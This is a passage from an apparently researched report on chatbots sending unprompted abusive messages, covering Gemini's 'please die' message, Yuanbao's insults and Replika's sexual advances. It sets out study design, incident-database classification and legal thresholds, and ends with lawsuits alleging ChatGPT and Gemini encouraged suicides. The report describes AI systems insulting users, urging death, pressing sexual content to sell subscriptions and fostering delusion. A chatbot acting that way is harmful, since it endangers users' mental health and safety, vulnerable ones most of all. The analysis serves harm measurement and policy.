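Namvarpour and colleagues had 102,585 reviews left after excluding some for length, and the 800 harassment complaints made up 0.78% of them. If harassed users are ten times as likely as others to write a review, about 0.08% of users were harassed. If they are a tenth as likely, because they delete the app in disgust or feel too ashamed to mention it, the share is about 7%. Nobody knows the ratio, and these two plausible guesses give estimates that differ almost a hundredfold.

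Who chooses to post a review also affects how severe the harm looks. Angry customers have reason to use strong words, especially if they felt the app was using sex to get their money. "Traumatized" is also an everyday word for being very upset, and a review can't show whether its writer had a psychiatric disorder, or whether any disorder began before they installed the app. But the worst-affected users may not post reviews, for example because they are children who don't want a parent to find out or because they died after an abusive message.

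Donated chat logs avoid part of this problem because the users don't pick out their worst moments. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 114 chat histories from 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, excluding those that were only fictional storytelling. It found harm linked to the chatbot in 12 histories (10.5%). With so few histories, the true share among similar donors could be from about 6% to 18%. Most of this harm was dependence on the chatbot or negative feelings, and little involved hostile replies.

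Logs contain only what people typed, so they don't show the harm to a user who reads an insult, closes the app and cries. Only 167 of the 303 people originally surveyed agreed to share their conversations, and those with the most painful or embarrassing chats may well have refused.

### A companion or a homework tool?

Abuse from a companion could be worse than abuse from a tool because the user is attached to the companion, while a student insulted by a homework tool can switch to another one. One woman in the study by Nguyen and colleagues confided in a chatbot called Gackt about her boyfriend. Its replies were sometimes harsh, and she told it that she felt blamed for what had happened. Yet she kept asking for its advice and suggested that they date. She also said that talking to an AI made her sad because she felt she had no one else.

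The second difference is that Replika users described advances that resumed day after day, whereas Gemini sent Reddy a single message. Repeated harassment gives a user reason to dread the next conversation. It is also harder to dismiss as a one-off error, particularly when the user has already tried every available control.

The business motive may make harassment even worse. Some users received a blurred sexual picture followed by a request to pay for a subscription. They could reasonably conclude that the company wanted this to happen, and many directed their anger at its developers. Resenting the developers makes more sense than resenting a machine with no ill will, because people designed the sales pitch. This argument applies to sexual advances and to messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, but not to insults such as "You're a failure", which are unlikely to sell subscriptions.

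However, abuse seems likely to surprise a student who asks a true-or-false question more than someone using a companion, who may expect strong emotions from it. But many Replika users were surprised too, and some who had installed it as a journal or a source of support also felt that it had let down their trust. One user who had chosen the friend setting received "romantic selfies" while upset about a boyfriend.

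No study has directly compared general-purpose chatbots with companion chatbots. Most likely, an outburst from a general-purpose tool causes a sharp fright that fades, while hostility from a companion does more lasting harm to the people who depend on it. The harm probably depends on how someone uses a chatbot rather than how its maker sells it. A student might use the same chatbot as both tool and companion, asking it for homework help and for comfort. Most of the harmful episodes that Chandra and colleagues collected involved ChatGPT, a general-purpose tool, and in more than half of all episodes the person was looking for advice.

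### What a prospective study would have to measure

A prospective study would recruit people before any abuse occurred and follow them afterwards. It would need their full conversations, so that researchers could check whether the user had provoked the abuse. It would also need to regularly measure depression, anxiety, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and attachment to the chatbot.

Researchers would have to ask users about fear, shame and sleep within a day or so of an abusive message, then about symptoms and daily functioning after a week, a month and several months. Clinical interviews could establish whether people with high scores had a disorder. The study should also record whether users believed the message, suspected a human had written it, or told anyone about it. Researchers would have to keep in touch with people who stopped using the chatbot, since they may have been hurt the most.

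The comparison group should be similar users who had equally long conversations about the same subjects but received no abuse. Without that match, researchers could mistake the effect of a grim conversation for the effect of the hostile reply.

The main obstacle is that unprompted abuse is rare. At about 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average used earlier, a user receives about 1,350 replies a year. If one reply in a million is unprompted abuse, 100,000 volunteers would receive about 135 abusive replies in total over a year. If the rate is one in 100 million, they would receive one or two. A study of companion chatbots might need fewer people if hostility is more common there. For a general-purpose chatbot, only the developer could realistically find enough cases, by searching its logs and inviting the affected users to take part. It would have no measurements from before the abuse unless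 it had already been surveying its users.

Researchers would also have to help any participant who appeared suicidal. That help could prevent some of the harm they were trying to measure, so even a well-run study might underestimate the danger to unmonitored users.

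## How do incident databases and harm taxonomies classify these outputs?

Incident databases include the Gemini and Yuanbao cases, but the entries record far more about the abusive text than about its effect on the reader. The AI Incident Database files Gemini's "please die" message under toxic content. The OECD's monitor lists Yuanbao's insults as psychological harm, though it has no evidence of how the user felt. Most classification schemes have a category for such messages, but they differ in whether they sort them by content, effect or cause.

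An AI incident database collects reports of failures so that developers, regulators and researchers can find patterns and prevent repeats. What belongs in it depends on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists seven choices in designing a reporting system, including its policy goal, who submits reports, whether they can stay anonymous, and whether harm must already have occurred. The last choice matters a lot for abusive outputs because no known unprompted case has led to suicide, the outcome people fear most.

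### Incidents and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be to people's health, critical infrastructure, human or other legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, including a near miss.

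The definition doesn't mention psychological harm, but a note below it places psychological harm and harm to mental health under "health", so a message that makes someone ill is clearly an incident. The note sets no minimum severity. Gemini's message to Vidhay Reddy was an incident if fear and a few bad nights count as harm to health. If only a psychiatric disorder counts, it was a hazard, unless it also violated his rights.

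A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, or comparably serious damage of the other kinds. Perset and Aranda call seriousness "highly context-dependent" and leave each jurisdiction to define it, as some do in laws on reporting duties. Reddy's symptoms would probably not qualify as a serious incident. But the same message could plausibly have contributed to a death if it had reached someone who was already suicidal, which would make the event a serious hazard even though the harm it caused was fairly minor.

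Under the definitions, small incidents can also add up to a serious one. This could apply to a chatbot that mildly insulted thousands of people, even if none of them suffered much.

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, also distinguishes incidents by how close they came to causing harm. If a self-driving car runs a red light and a pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, that is a near miss. If the crossing is empty, harm is not imminent, but the same fault could cause harm in future. Gemini's message resembles the second case with respect to suicide, since nothing suggests that Reddy was at risk. A database limited to actual harm and near misses could therefore leave out the message's potential to contribute to a suicide, which is the most dangerous feature of the case.

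### The entries for Gemini and Yuanbao

The Gemini case is *Incident 845* in the AI Incident Database. The entry describes the message in two sentences, links to the conversation and two news reports, and lists both Reddy and "Gemini users" as harmed, although only Reddy is known to have received the message. Its labels, which come from a classification by the MIT AI Risk Repository, place the incident under "Exposure to toxic content" in the domain "Discrimination and Toxicity", with AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional.

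The last two labels fit what is known. In this scheme, "unintentional" means that the outcome was unexpected, which matches Google's account and doesn't require a view on whether the model had intentions. The category is less informative because it groups a message urging a particular reader to die with everything from child sexual abuse material to profanity. According to the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, it covers abusive, unsafe or inappropriate content of any kind. The domain is also a poor fit, because nothing in the message concerned Reddy's race, sex or membership of any other group.

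None of the labels records Reddy's fear or poor sleep. The linked news reports describe his reaction, but a researcher who counts incidents by label will miss it.

The entry's list of similar incidents, which software selects by comparing wording, isn't much help either. It includes a security robot that rolled over a child in a shopping centre, another that ended up in a fountain, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that posted racist messages on Twitter in 2016. The list omits the abusive messages Bing sent its testers, which are a much closer match.

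The database lists Yuanbao's insults to a programmer as incident 1382. Its only source is a Business Insider news report, *A popular Chinese chatbot told a user their coding request was 'stupid'* (2026). The article quotes the insults and Tencent's apology for a "negative experience", but does not describe how the user felt afterwards. The user has since deleted the original post, so the archived article preserves evidence that might otherwise have been lost.

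The OECD's monitor, which tracks AI incidents in the news, classifies the same event differently. *Tencent Yuanbao AI Insults User Due to Model Malfunction* lists the harm type as "Psychological". According to its AI-generated explanation, the chatbot "directly caused harm to the user by offensive language". On this reasoning, the insult itself counts as harm, regardless of how the user reacted.

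That rule is easy to apply, but taken literally it would count every rude reply as an incident. It also omits a requirement in the OECD's own definition, under which offensive language counts only if it harms somebody's health or violates their rights. The press reported only that the user was "taken aback", which is weak evidence of harm to health.

For the obscene New Year picture in February, the OECD entry lists two harm types, "Psychological" and "Human or fundamental rights". The explanation refers to the user's dignity, reputation and portrait rights. The rights category fits the definition better, since a violation of someone's rights doesn't depend on how upset they were. It is less clear how a picture that the chatbot apparently showed only to him could have damaged his reputation.

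The two entries also list the same chatbot under different industries. The coding insults are under "IT infrastructure and hosting", and the picture is under "Media, social platforms, and marketing". Anyone who filters the monitor by either industry would find only one of the cases. Both entries carry a notice that their content doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

### How other schemes would file the same message

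CSET has classified incidents from the AI Incident Database under two editions of its own scheme. The first, described on the database's *CSETv0* page, covered 100 incidents and marked 18 as psychological harm, the second most common type, just behind harm to social or political systems. Yet that edition's severity levels referred to injury, property, politics and civil liberties, not psychological harm.

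The second edition dropped psychological harm as a category. Hoffmann and Frase divide harm into tangible harm, which other people can observe and verify, and intangible harm, which they usually can't. The only intangible harms the second edition records are detrimental content (such as misinformation and hate speech), differential treatment of protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase accept that psychological harm matters too, but they chose these categories because they were common in the database, interested policymakers, and were fairly easy to assess.

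The result is lopsided. Scraped skin counts as a tangible harm, while several sleepless nights have no category of their own.

CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm than about tangible harm. In one case, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match kept mistaking the referee's bald head for the ball and failed to broadcast the action. Some people might call that an inconvenience, while others might call it emotional distress for the referee or the fans. A count of psychological harms may therefore depend heavily on who annotates the incidents.

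*A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) sets out nine broad types of harm and 69 specific harms for AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and other automated systems. Annotators can assign several harms to one incident. They mark a harm as actual if the sources explicitly state that it occurred, and as potential if the sources suggest that it is reasonably likely. The paper also compares nine schemes, of which only CSET's has no category for psychological harm.

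The OECD has also proposed a standard form for reporting incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduces 88 possible questions to 29, seven of them mandatory. The mandatory questions include severity and harm type, and "psychological" is one of the harm types. Reporters can select more than one severity level, so they could mark a single message as both an incident and a serious hazard.

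The latest revision comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database. The tracker began with ten kinds of harm based on CSET's scheme and has since added three, including psychological harm, a category CSET had removed. It also adds a severity rating for psychological harm.

The table shows how the two best-documented cases would probably be classified. The first label for Gemini comes from the database, and the OECD's monitor lists the Yuanbao insults as an incident of psychological harm. The other placements are based on each scheme's definitions and the press reports.

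| Scheme | Gemini's message to Reddy | Yuanbao's insults about code |
|---|---|---|
| MIT risk categories | Exposure to toxic content | Exposure to toxic content |
| CSET, first edition | Psychological harm | Psychological harm, if the user was upset |
| CSET, second edition | Probably detrimental content | Possibly detrimental content |
| AIAAIC | Harassment (actual), loss of life (potential) | Perhaps dignity loss |
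| OECD reporting form | Incident and serious hazard, psychological | Incident, psychological |
| MIT tracker | Psychological harm | Psychological harm, if any |

The classifications under AIAAIC's taxonomy are the most debatable because its definitions are the most specific. Harassment has to make someone feel "alarmed or threatened". Reddy clearly felt that way, but a programmer whom a chatbot told to get lost may not have. "Dignity loss" covers disrespect, but the definition also mentions consequences such as lost relationships and public stigma, and there is no sign of these in the Yuanbao case.

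"Trauma" in this scheme means severe and lasting emotional shock. An annotator who took Reddy's phrase "post-traumatic stress" literally might apply this label to him. The "self-harm" category covers people who deliberately seek out or share hurtful content about themselves. Reddy did neither, so the category does not fit his case, even though the message urged suicide.

Abercrombie and colleagues tested their definitions on 39 incidents, making more than 1,000 annotations over nine rounds. They used a standard measure of agreement between annotators and revised definitions that caused disputes. All the annotators belonged to the group that wrote the scheme, so outsiders might well agree less often.

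### What each way of filing hides

Anyone with a screenshot can file an output by its content, without interviewing the user or knowing how the model works. But the same words can frighten one reader and amuse another, and a content label doesn't distinguish the two cases. It can also group unprompted abuse with solicited output, such as the same message written for a role-play.

Classifying incidents by their effects comes closer to what matters, but databases rarely have the evidence to do it. Reddy described his reaction in interviews, so an annotator can mark the harm as actual. The Yuanbao user apparently said very little about his feelings. He may have been less upset, or journalists may not have asked. Annotators can't distinguish these possibilities from reported effects alone, so the classification partly depends on who is willing to talk to the press.

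The MIT tracker's lowest rating, "Negligible", also covers incidents with no reported harm of the type being rated. An insult that did no harm would therefore get the same rating as one whose effect nobody investigated. This could be a serious mistake for users at risk, who may not complain. A separate "unknown" rating would separate the two cases.

Engineers might prefer to classify incidents by cause, because they want to know what to repair. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes one such scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, which records the technical and organisational factors behind an incident. The MIT categories also include one for such causes, "Lack of capability or robustness". Yuanbao's insults could reasonably go there, because Tencent blamed them on a rare anomaly in its model's output.

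The category for AI systems that fail to perform reliably is the largest in the database, with 253 of the 988 incidents that have MIT labels. It is broad enough that an insult could be filed alongside a crash or a misread photograph. Filing by cause also requires someone to know the cause, and outsiders don't know it in either case.

A single database could record the text, whether the abuse was directed at the reader, whether the user had requested or provoked it, what effect the user reported and how long it lasted, and the cause if anyone has established it. The OECD's reporting form comes fairly close to this. It has a field for unintended or wrongful use, which would cover most jailbreaks, and another for the steps needed to reproduce the incident.

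Its optional question about the amount of harm is the part least suited to these outputs. The listed answers are economic losses, deaths, injuries, the number of people affected and compensation, plus a box for anything else. The question has no standard field for how long someone was afraid or whether they had been suicidal before the message. Perset and colleagues also note that the severity field in the OECD's existing monitor mostly relates to physical harm.

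### Missing reports

Both the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor depend mainly on published reports. Anyone can nominate an item for the database, and its staff also search for new cases. Hoffmann and Frase found that more than 99% of its reports were in English in March 2023, and they warn that newsworthy harms are probably over-represented. The Yuanbao insults came to light on a Chinese social network, but the database's only source for them is one English-language article. A similar case that no English-language journalist noticed could easily be missing.

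The OECD's monitor searches more widely, and the OECD says it scans 150,000 news sources around the world and collects over a million stories a day. It will still miss a user who reads an insult and tells nobody. Perset and colleagues describe plans to accept reports from the public, and their form has an option for people who were affected themselves. This could bring in cases that never reach the news, though the reports would be harder to verify.

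Companies are in the best position to supply the missing data, because they have records of the conversations and receive the complaints. But Abercrombie and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to publish incidents that could expose them to lawsuits or bad publicity, and that users often find complaint systems hard to locate and slow to respond.

The number of entries in an incident database doesn't measure how often chatbots abuse their users. Namvarpour and colleagues found 800 app-store reviews that complained of sexual harassment by Replika, and a database organised by incident might reasonably cover them all with one entry. A single message to one student has its own entry because it made headlines.

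The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the news reports in its incident monitor into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes. A rising share could mean that a problem is getting worse, or that journalists have become more interested in it.

### Duplicate and merged events

Counts also depend on what a database treats as one event. The AI Incident Database groups later cases under the first one if they involve the same system, causes and harms, and calls them variants. Variants don't need outside news coverage, so if other Gemini users received similar messages, they could add theirs to incident 845. This prevents repeated reports of one fault from being counted as separate faults, but someone who counts only the main entries can't tell whether a message reached one person or thousands.

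Databases can also make the opposite error and merge unrelated events. OECD's *Google Gemini Implicated in User Suicide and Mass Misinformation, Prompts Safeguards* combines a lawsuit over a man's suicide in Florida with complaints about wrong answers in Google's search summaries. The record lists death, psychological harm and harm to the public interest, but the reason given for classifying the event as an incident concerns only the suicide. A researcher counting cases of psychological harm would include the record, but one looking for patterns might wrongly connect the death to search errors.

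Hoffmann and Frase report that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both show a steep rise in incidents but give very different totals. They think the totals probably differ because the databases define harm and collect reports in different ways.

### Labels made by language models

Humans once did much of the labelling. For the second edition of CSET's taxonomy, two annotators independently classified each incident and others reviewed their work, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page. CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents this way before stopping in June 2024. Gemini told Reddy to die five months later, and that incident, number 845, has only the MIT labels, which a language model produced.

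The main reason for automating classification is the volume of reports. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* argues that automation could cope with a rapid increase in reports and apply new categories to old incidents. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor first uses the smaller GPT-4o mini to remove news events that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards, then uses the larger GPT-4o to classify each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or neither.

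The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that its automated labeling tool agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, so automated labels aren't necessarily worse than human ones. But experts often disagree about psychological harm, so this overall comparison doesn't show that the tool is reliable for abusive messages. A separate test on abuse cases would be more useful, especially one that includes both trivial insults and messages urging suicide.

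The monitor also seems to label similar events inconsistently. The two Yuanbao entries involve the same chatbot, company and basic failure, but their labels for harm and industry differ. Some of the difference may come from the news articles emphasising different things. The monitor's developers could check by running the same articles through the model several times and by having it label both events together.

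Better models would make labels more consistent, and they could relabel every old entry with little effort if a database added a category for directed abuse. But they can't supply facts that the sources lack, which may include how long a user's fear lasted and whether the user was already suicidal.

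## When does the law treat this harm as serious?

Most legal rules would not treat an abusive chatbot message as serious harm if it only frightened the reader. European reporting duties require serious harm to health, many common-law courts require a psychiatric illness, and the relevant British offences can be committed only by a person with a guilty state of mind. If the reader attempted suicide, more of these rules could apply, but someone would still have to link the attempt to the message. Chinese law has a lower threshold because it protects personal dignity as well as health.

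In November 2024, before most of these rules took effect, Gemini generated a message telling Vidhay Reddy to die. To compare the rules, suppose a chatbot generated the same message today for two adults. One is startled but otherwise unharmed. The other is already suicidal and attempts suicide that night, but survives.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of several harms, including death and "serious harm to a person's health". The definition doesn't mention mental health.

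The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes "serious psychological disease" in that category, and treats a disease as serious if it impairs significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning, or requires hospital treatment. Reddy's fear and few nights of bad sleep would not meet this standard, but a depression that kept him from his studies probably would. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version of the guidance.

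Under the draft, a malfunction causes harm if the harm would probably not have occurred without it. Indirect effects count, as when an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. A suicide attempt prompted by a message could also count. Violations of fundamental rights are a separate ground, but only if they involve significant interference on a large scale, so one insult to one person's dignity would not be enough.

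These thresholds rarely matter for ordinary chatbots, because Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports only from providers of high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices and software that screens job applicants or calculates credit scores. Homework and companion chatbots aren't normally high-risk.

Amendments that the European Union adopted in 2026 did not close this gap. They put the AI Office, part of the European Commission, in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which would include Gemini. But companies must report serious incidents only for the high-risk ones. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. The reporting duty was originally due to start in August 2026, and it is unclear how much of it applies before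 the new dates.

The amendments also ban AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. If a system wasn't designed for this purpose, the ban applies only where such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate. There is no similar ban on abusive text, and one would be hard to apply to a message that nobody can reliably reproduce.

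### The code for general-purpose models

A separate part of the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, whether or not a product built on them is high-risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how they can comply. Google has signed the code, which is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still report serious incidents.

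Signatories must report serious harm to a person's health, "mental and/or physical", within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, or within ten days if someone died. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report. Signatories must then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, followed by a final report that analyses the cause.

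This is the European rule most likely to cover a case like Gemini's, but its threshold is high and rather vague. The code doesn't define serious mental harm. The draft guidance for high-risk systems does, but it expressly excludes incidents with general-purpose models, so its definition is useful only as a comparison.

The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Gemini's message to Reddy fits this definition if the incident that could have happened is a suicide. A near miss doesn't require its own report, but a company might mention it in a later report on a serious incident. The company might also have to revise its safety documentation if the near miss materially undermines its case that the model's risks are acceptable.

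Coverage depends more on the developer's size than on the users' vulnerability. The European Commission says the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. A small firm that runs a companion chatbot on someone else's model would not normally have this duty, even if its users were more isolated and more attached to the chatbot than Gemini's users are.

### California and other US states

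The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. It defines them by their capabilities, such as meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots, and Gemini could well be one of them.

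The law bars operators from offering such a chatbot unless they maintain a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". "Please die" seems to be such content. But the law requires a protocol, and one failure doesn't prove that Google had none. A court would probably ask whether the protocol covered messages that the chatbot produces on its own, or only replies to users who mention suicide.

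Anyone who suffers "injury in fact" from a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The statute does not require a psychiatric illness. Courts have used the phrase "injury in fact" mostly to decide who may sue, and it usually means a real and personal injury, though not necessarily a large one. Reddy's fear might meet that test, but showing a violation would be harder.

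From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This count would miss a user like Reddy, who mentioned no suicidal thoughts and so would get no referral.

California's second law on the subject, SB 1119, or Adam's Law, comes closer to setting a threshold for psychological harm. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. Operators that admit children will have to publish a safety policy, undergo independent audits, and assess the risk of several harms before they release a chatbot. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, one of these harms is severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child".

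CalChamber (2026), a business group, had objected that this standard was "incredibly difficult to interpret, let alone implement", partly because it covers everyone up to the age of 18. The group also asked for closer links to existing law in the clauses on privacy and discrimination. The version that the Assembly analysed has such links and keeps the psychological standard. The objection has some force, since a message that terrifies an eight-year-old may amuse a 17-year-old. But courts already apply similarly loose tests to adults' emotional distress, so vagueness alone is not a strong reason to leave psychological harm out.

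The word "reasonable" could matter more, because it seems to set the standard for harm by how an ordinary child would react, and a suicidal child is most likely to be hurt by such a message. The law partly makes up for this by requiring operators to refer children in crisis to help, but that protects only children whose distress the operator notices.

Twelve states had passed companion-chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Three were already in effect, and the other nine will take effect in 2027. All 12 require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Five, including Colorado's and Connecticut's, cover any bot that simulates human conversation, so they don't depend on whether Gemini counts as a companion. However, these protocols respond to what a user writes, so they don't address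 an unprovoked abusive message to someone asking about grandparents.

A few rules apply to what the chatbot writes. Connecticut will forbid companies from offering minors a companion bot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions. New York passed another law in October 2026, in force from January 2027. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that it bars developers from designing chatbots for minors that encourage self-harm. Because the law uses the word "designing", a developer could argue that a rare malfunction isn't a design feature.

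No federal statute appears to set a comparable threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced that year and also covers proposals in Congress.

### The United Kingdom

British criminal law comes closest to covering this kind of message, but it requires human intent. The Online Safety Act 2023 made it an offence to encourage or assist another person's serious self-harm. Prosecutors must show that the defendant did something capable of encouraging or assisting self-harm and intended it to have that effect. The older offence of encouraging suicide also requires intent. The text "Please die" is arguably capable of encouraging suicide, but a language model isn't a legal person, and nobody at Google intended the message.

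The Act's other communications offences don't apply, for similar reasons. One covers threats of death or serious harm, and Gemini's message contained no threat. Another requires a sender who knows the information is false and intends it to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm". An earlier version of the bill contained a broader offence of harmful communications, but it would still have required a sender who intended to cause psychological harm "amounting to at least serious distress". The government dropped that offence in 2022 after criticism that it endangered free speech.

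The Act also requires companies to deal with illegal content. These duties apply to search services and to services where users can share material with each other, so they cover some chatbots but not others. In February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the duties to all AI chatbots.

Widening the Act's scope may not help with unprompted abuse. Content is illegal under the Act only if there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of an offence, including the mental element. For content from a bot, the relevant state of mind is that of the person presumed to control it. Google did not want Gemini to tell anyone to die, so the message would probably still be lawful unless an extension also changed that test.

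The Act's rules for children avoid this problem. Services within its scope that children are likely to use must protect them from content that encourages suicide or self-harm, whatever anyone intended. Services have no equivalent duty to keep such content from adults.

### China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on human-like AI interaction in December 2025. The draft would prohibit providers from harming users' physical health by encouraging or glorifying suicide, or harming their dignity and mental health through verbal violence or emotional manipulation. This wording describes unprompted abuse more directly than any of the Western rules. The draft would also require a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly states that they intend to commit suicide.

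The draft covers services that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally, which clearly includes companion chatbots. Yuanbao was correcting a user's code when it produced insults in January 2026, so Tencent could argue that the draft does not cover it, even if the insults sounded human.

Yuanbao is already subject to China's 2023 rules on generative AI. These require providers to respect other people's rights and not to endanger their physical or mental health. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. This duty has no severity threshold like the EU's, but it applies only to illegal content, and it is not obvious whether an ordinary rude remark is illegal.

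The OECD's entry on the February Yuanbao case mentions personality rights, which come from China's Civil Code. These rights protect interests such as health, reputation and control over one's own image, as well as a general interest in human dignity. The code's right to health expressly includes mental health.

The man in Xi'an would have a weak claim for harm to his reputation, since he apparently received the obscene New Year picture in private. A claim based on dignity would be stronger. If a court found that his dignity had been violated, it could order an apology without finding that he had become ill, though Tencent had already apologised. Damages for emotional harm require serious mental distress, and little in the press reports suggests he suffered it.

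He would probably also need to show that Tencent was at fault. In a case reported in January 2026 over a chatbot's false answer, the Hangzhou Internet Court applied ordinary fault liability and rejected the stricter rule for defective products. A company that had taken reasonable precautions against a very rare output might therefore owe nothing.

### Distress and illness in civil claims

In common-law countries such as England, someone who suffers only fright or sadness because of another person's carelessness usually can't recover damages. English courts require a recognised psychiatric illness. American states vary, and many add conditions such as physical danger or physical symptoms. Canada's Supreme Court dropped the requirement of a recognised illness in 2017, but a claimant must still prove a serious and prolonged mental disturbance.

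Courts set a threshold for liability because distress is common, easy to exaggerate and hard to measure, and a company that had to pay for every upset customer could face enormous liability. These reasons apply more strongly to Yuanbao's "get lost" than to a message urging death, but the threshold depends on the victim's condition rather than the words.

Claims for deliberate harm have a lower bar for foreseeability but still require intent. In *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897), a man told a woman as a joke that her husband had been badly injured. She became seriously ill from the shock and won her case. As in Reddy's case, a few false words caused the harm, but the man meant her to believe them. English harassment law allows damages for anxiety alone but requires conduct on at least two occasions, so Gemini's single message would not qualify even if a person had sent it.

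A defendant is generally liable for the full extent of a victim's injury, even if the victim was unusually fragile. For example, a careless driver who hits someone with brittle bones pays for the whole injury. English judges extended this rule to psychological harm in *Page v Smith* (1995). A man was physically unhurt in a car crash, but his chronic fatigue syndrome returned. The driver was liable because some personal injury to the man had been foreseeable.

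This rule helps a vulnerable reader less than it seems to, because it usually determines how much a defendant must pay after the court has found that some injury was foreseeable. *Mustapha v Culligan* (2008), a Canadian case, is closer to the situation of an unexpected chatbot message. A man saw a dead fly in a sealed bottle of drinking water and developed major depression, a phobia and anxiety. The supplier had been careless and the man's illness was real, but he lost because a person of ordinary fortitude would not foreseeably have become ill. The court added that the result might have been different if the supplier had known about his particular sensitivity.

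Whether a chatbot developer knows its users in that sense is an open question. It may know nothing about a particular student's state of mind, but OpenAI's estimates of how many of its users are suicidal show that a large developer knows it has such users. I think courts should take that into account, because a developer with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some will react in ways it could not expect from one ordinary customer.

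When a suicide attempt causes physical injury, the rule against claims for mere distress does not bar a claim, but causation is still an obstacle. American courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link to the defendant, with exceptions that differ between states. English law is more open to such claims. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), an employer was liable for the suicide of a worker who had become severely depressed after an accident at its factory.

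In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health", but not mere distress. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims will have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless.

In California, a company can no longer escape liability by arguing that its AI caused the harm autonomously. O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) mentions this change among several AI laws that Governor Newsom signed in October 2025. A company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or had another cause.

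### Three lawsuits over deaths

The best-known lawsuits concern long conversations, mostly affectionate ones. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, in Florida. He had spent months talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims proceed. She declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech, and she allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product for claims about its design. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several others on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

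In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and offered to help write a suicide note. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as he did. OpenAI denies causing his death and argues that he misused the product and that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to seek help.

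In March 2026 Joel Gavalas sued Google over the death of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. According to the complaint, Gemini played the role of Jonathan's wife, drew him into a delusion with real-world missions, and then presented his death as a way for them to be together. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis line many times. Neither this case nor the Raines' appears to have reached a verdict.

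These families can point to months of messages that show how the person's thinking changed and what the company's systems could have detected. They can also blame design choices, such as memory, flattery and a tendency to keep conversations going. Someone who attempted suicide after one hostile message would have a much shorter record. The company would reply that the person was already suicidal, and that its product had shown no sign of danger until the last message.

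A single unprompted message would be easier to litigate in other respects. Nobody could plausibly argue that "please die" was good advice taken out of context, and Google has already said that the message to Reddy broke its policies. The output therefore resembles a manufacturing defect, which in law means a departure from the product's intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. American courts generally don't ask whether the maker was careful when a product has such a defect. But every user runs the same model, so a court might instead treat the rare failure as a design defect and ask whether a safer design was feasible.

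The Reddy case would also help a later victim. Gemini had already told a user to die, and news outlets worldwide had covered it, so Google could hardly argue that a repeat was unforeseeable.

### One message, two readers

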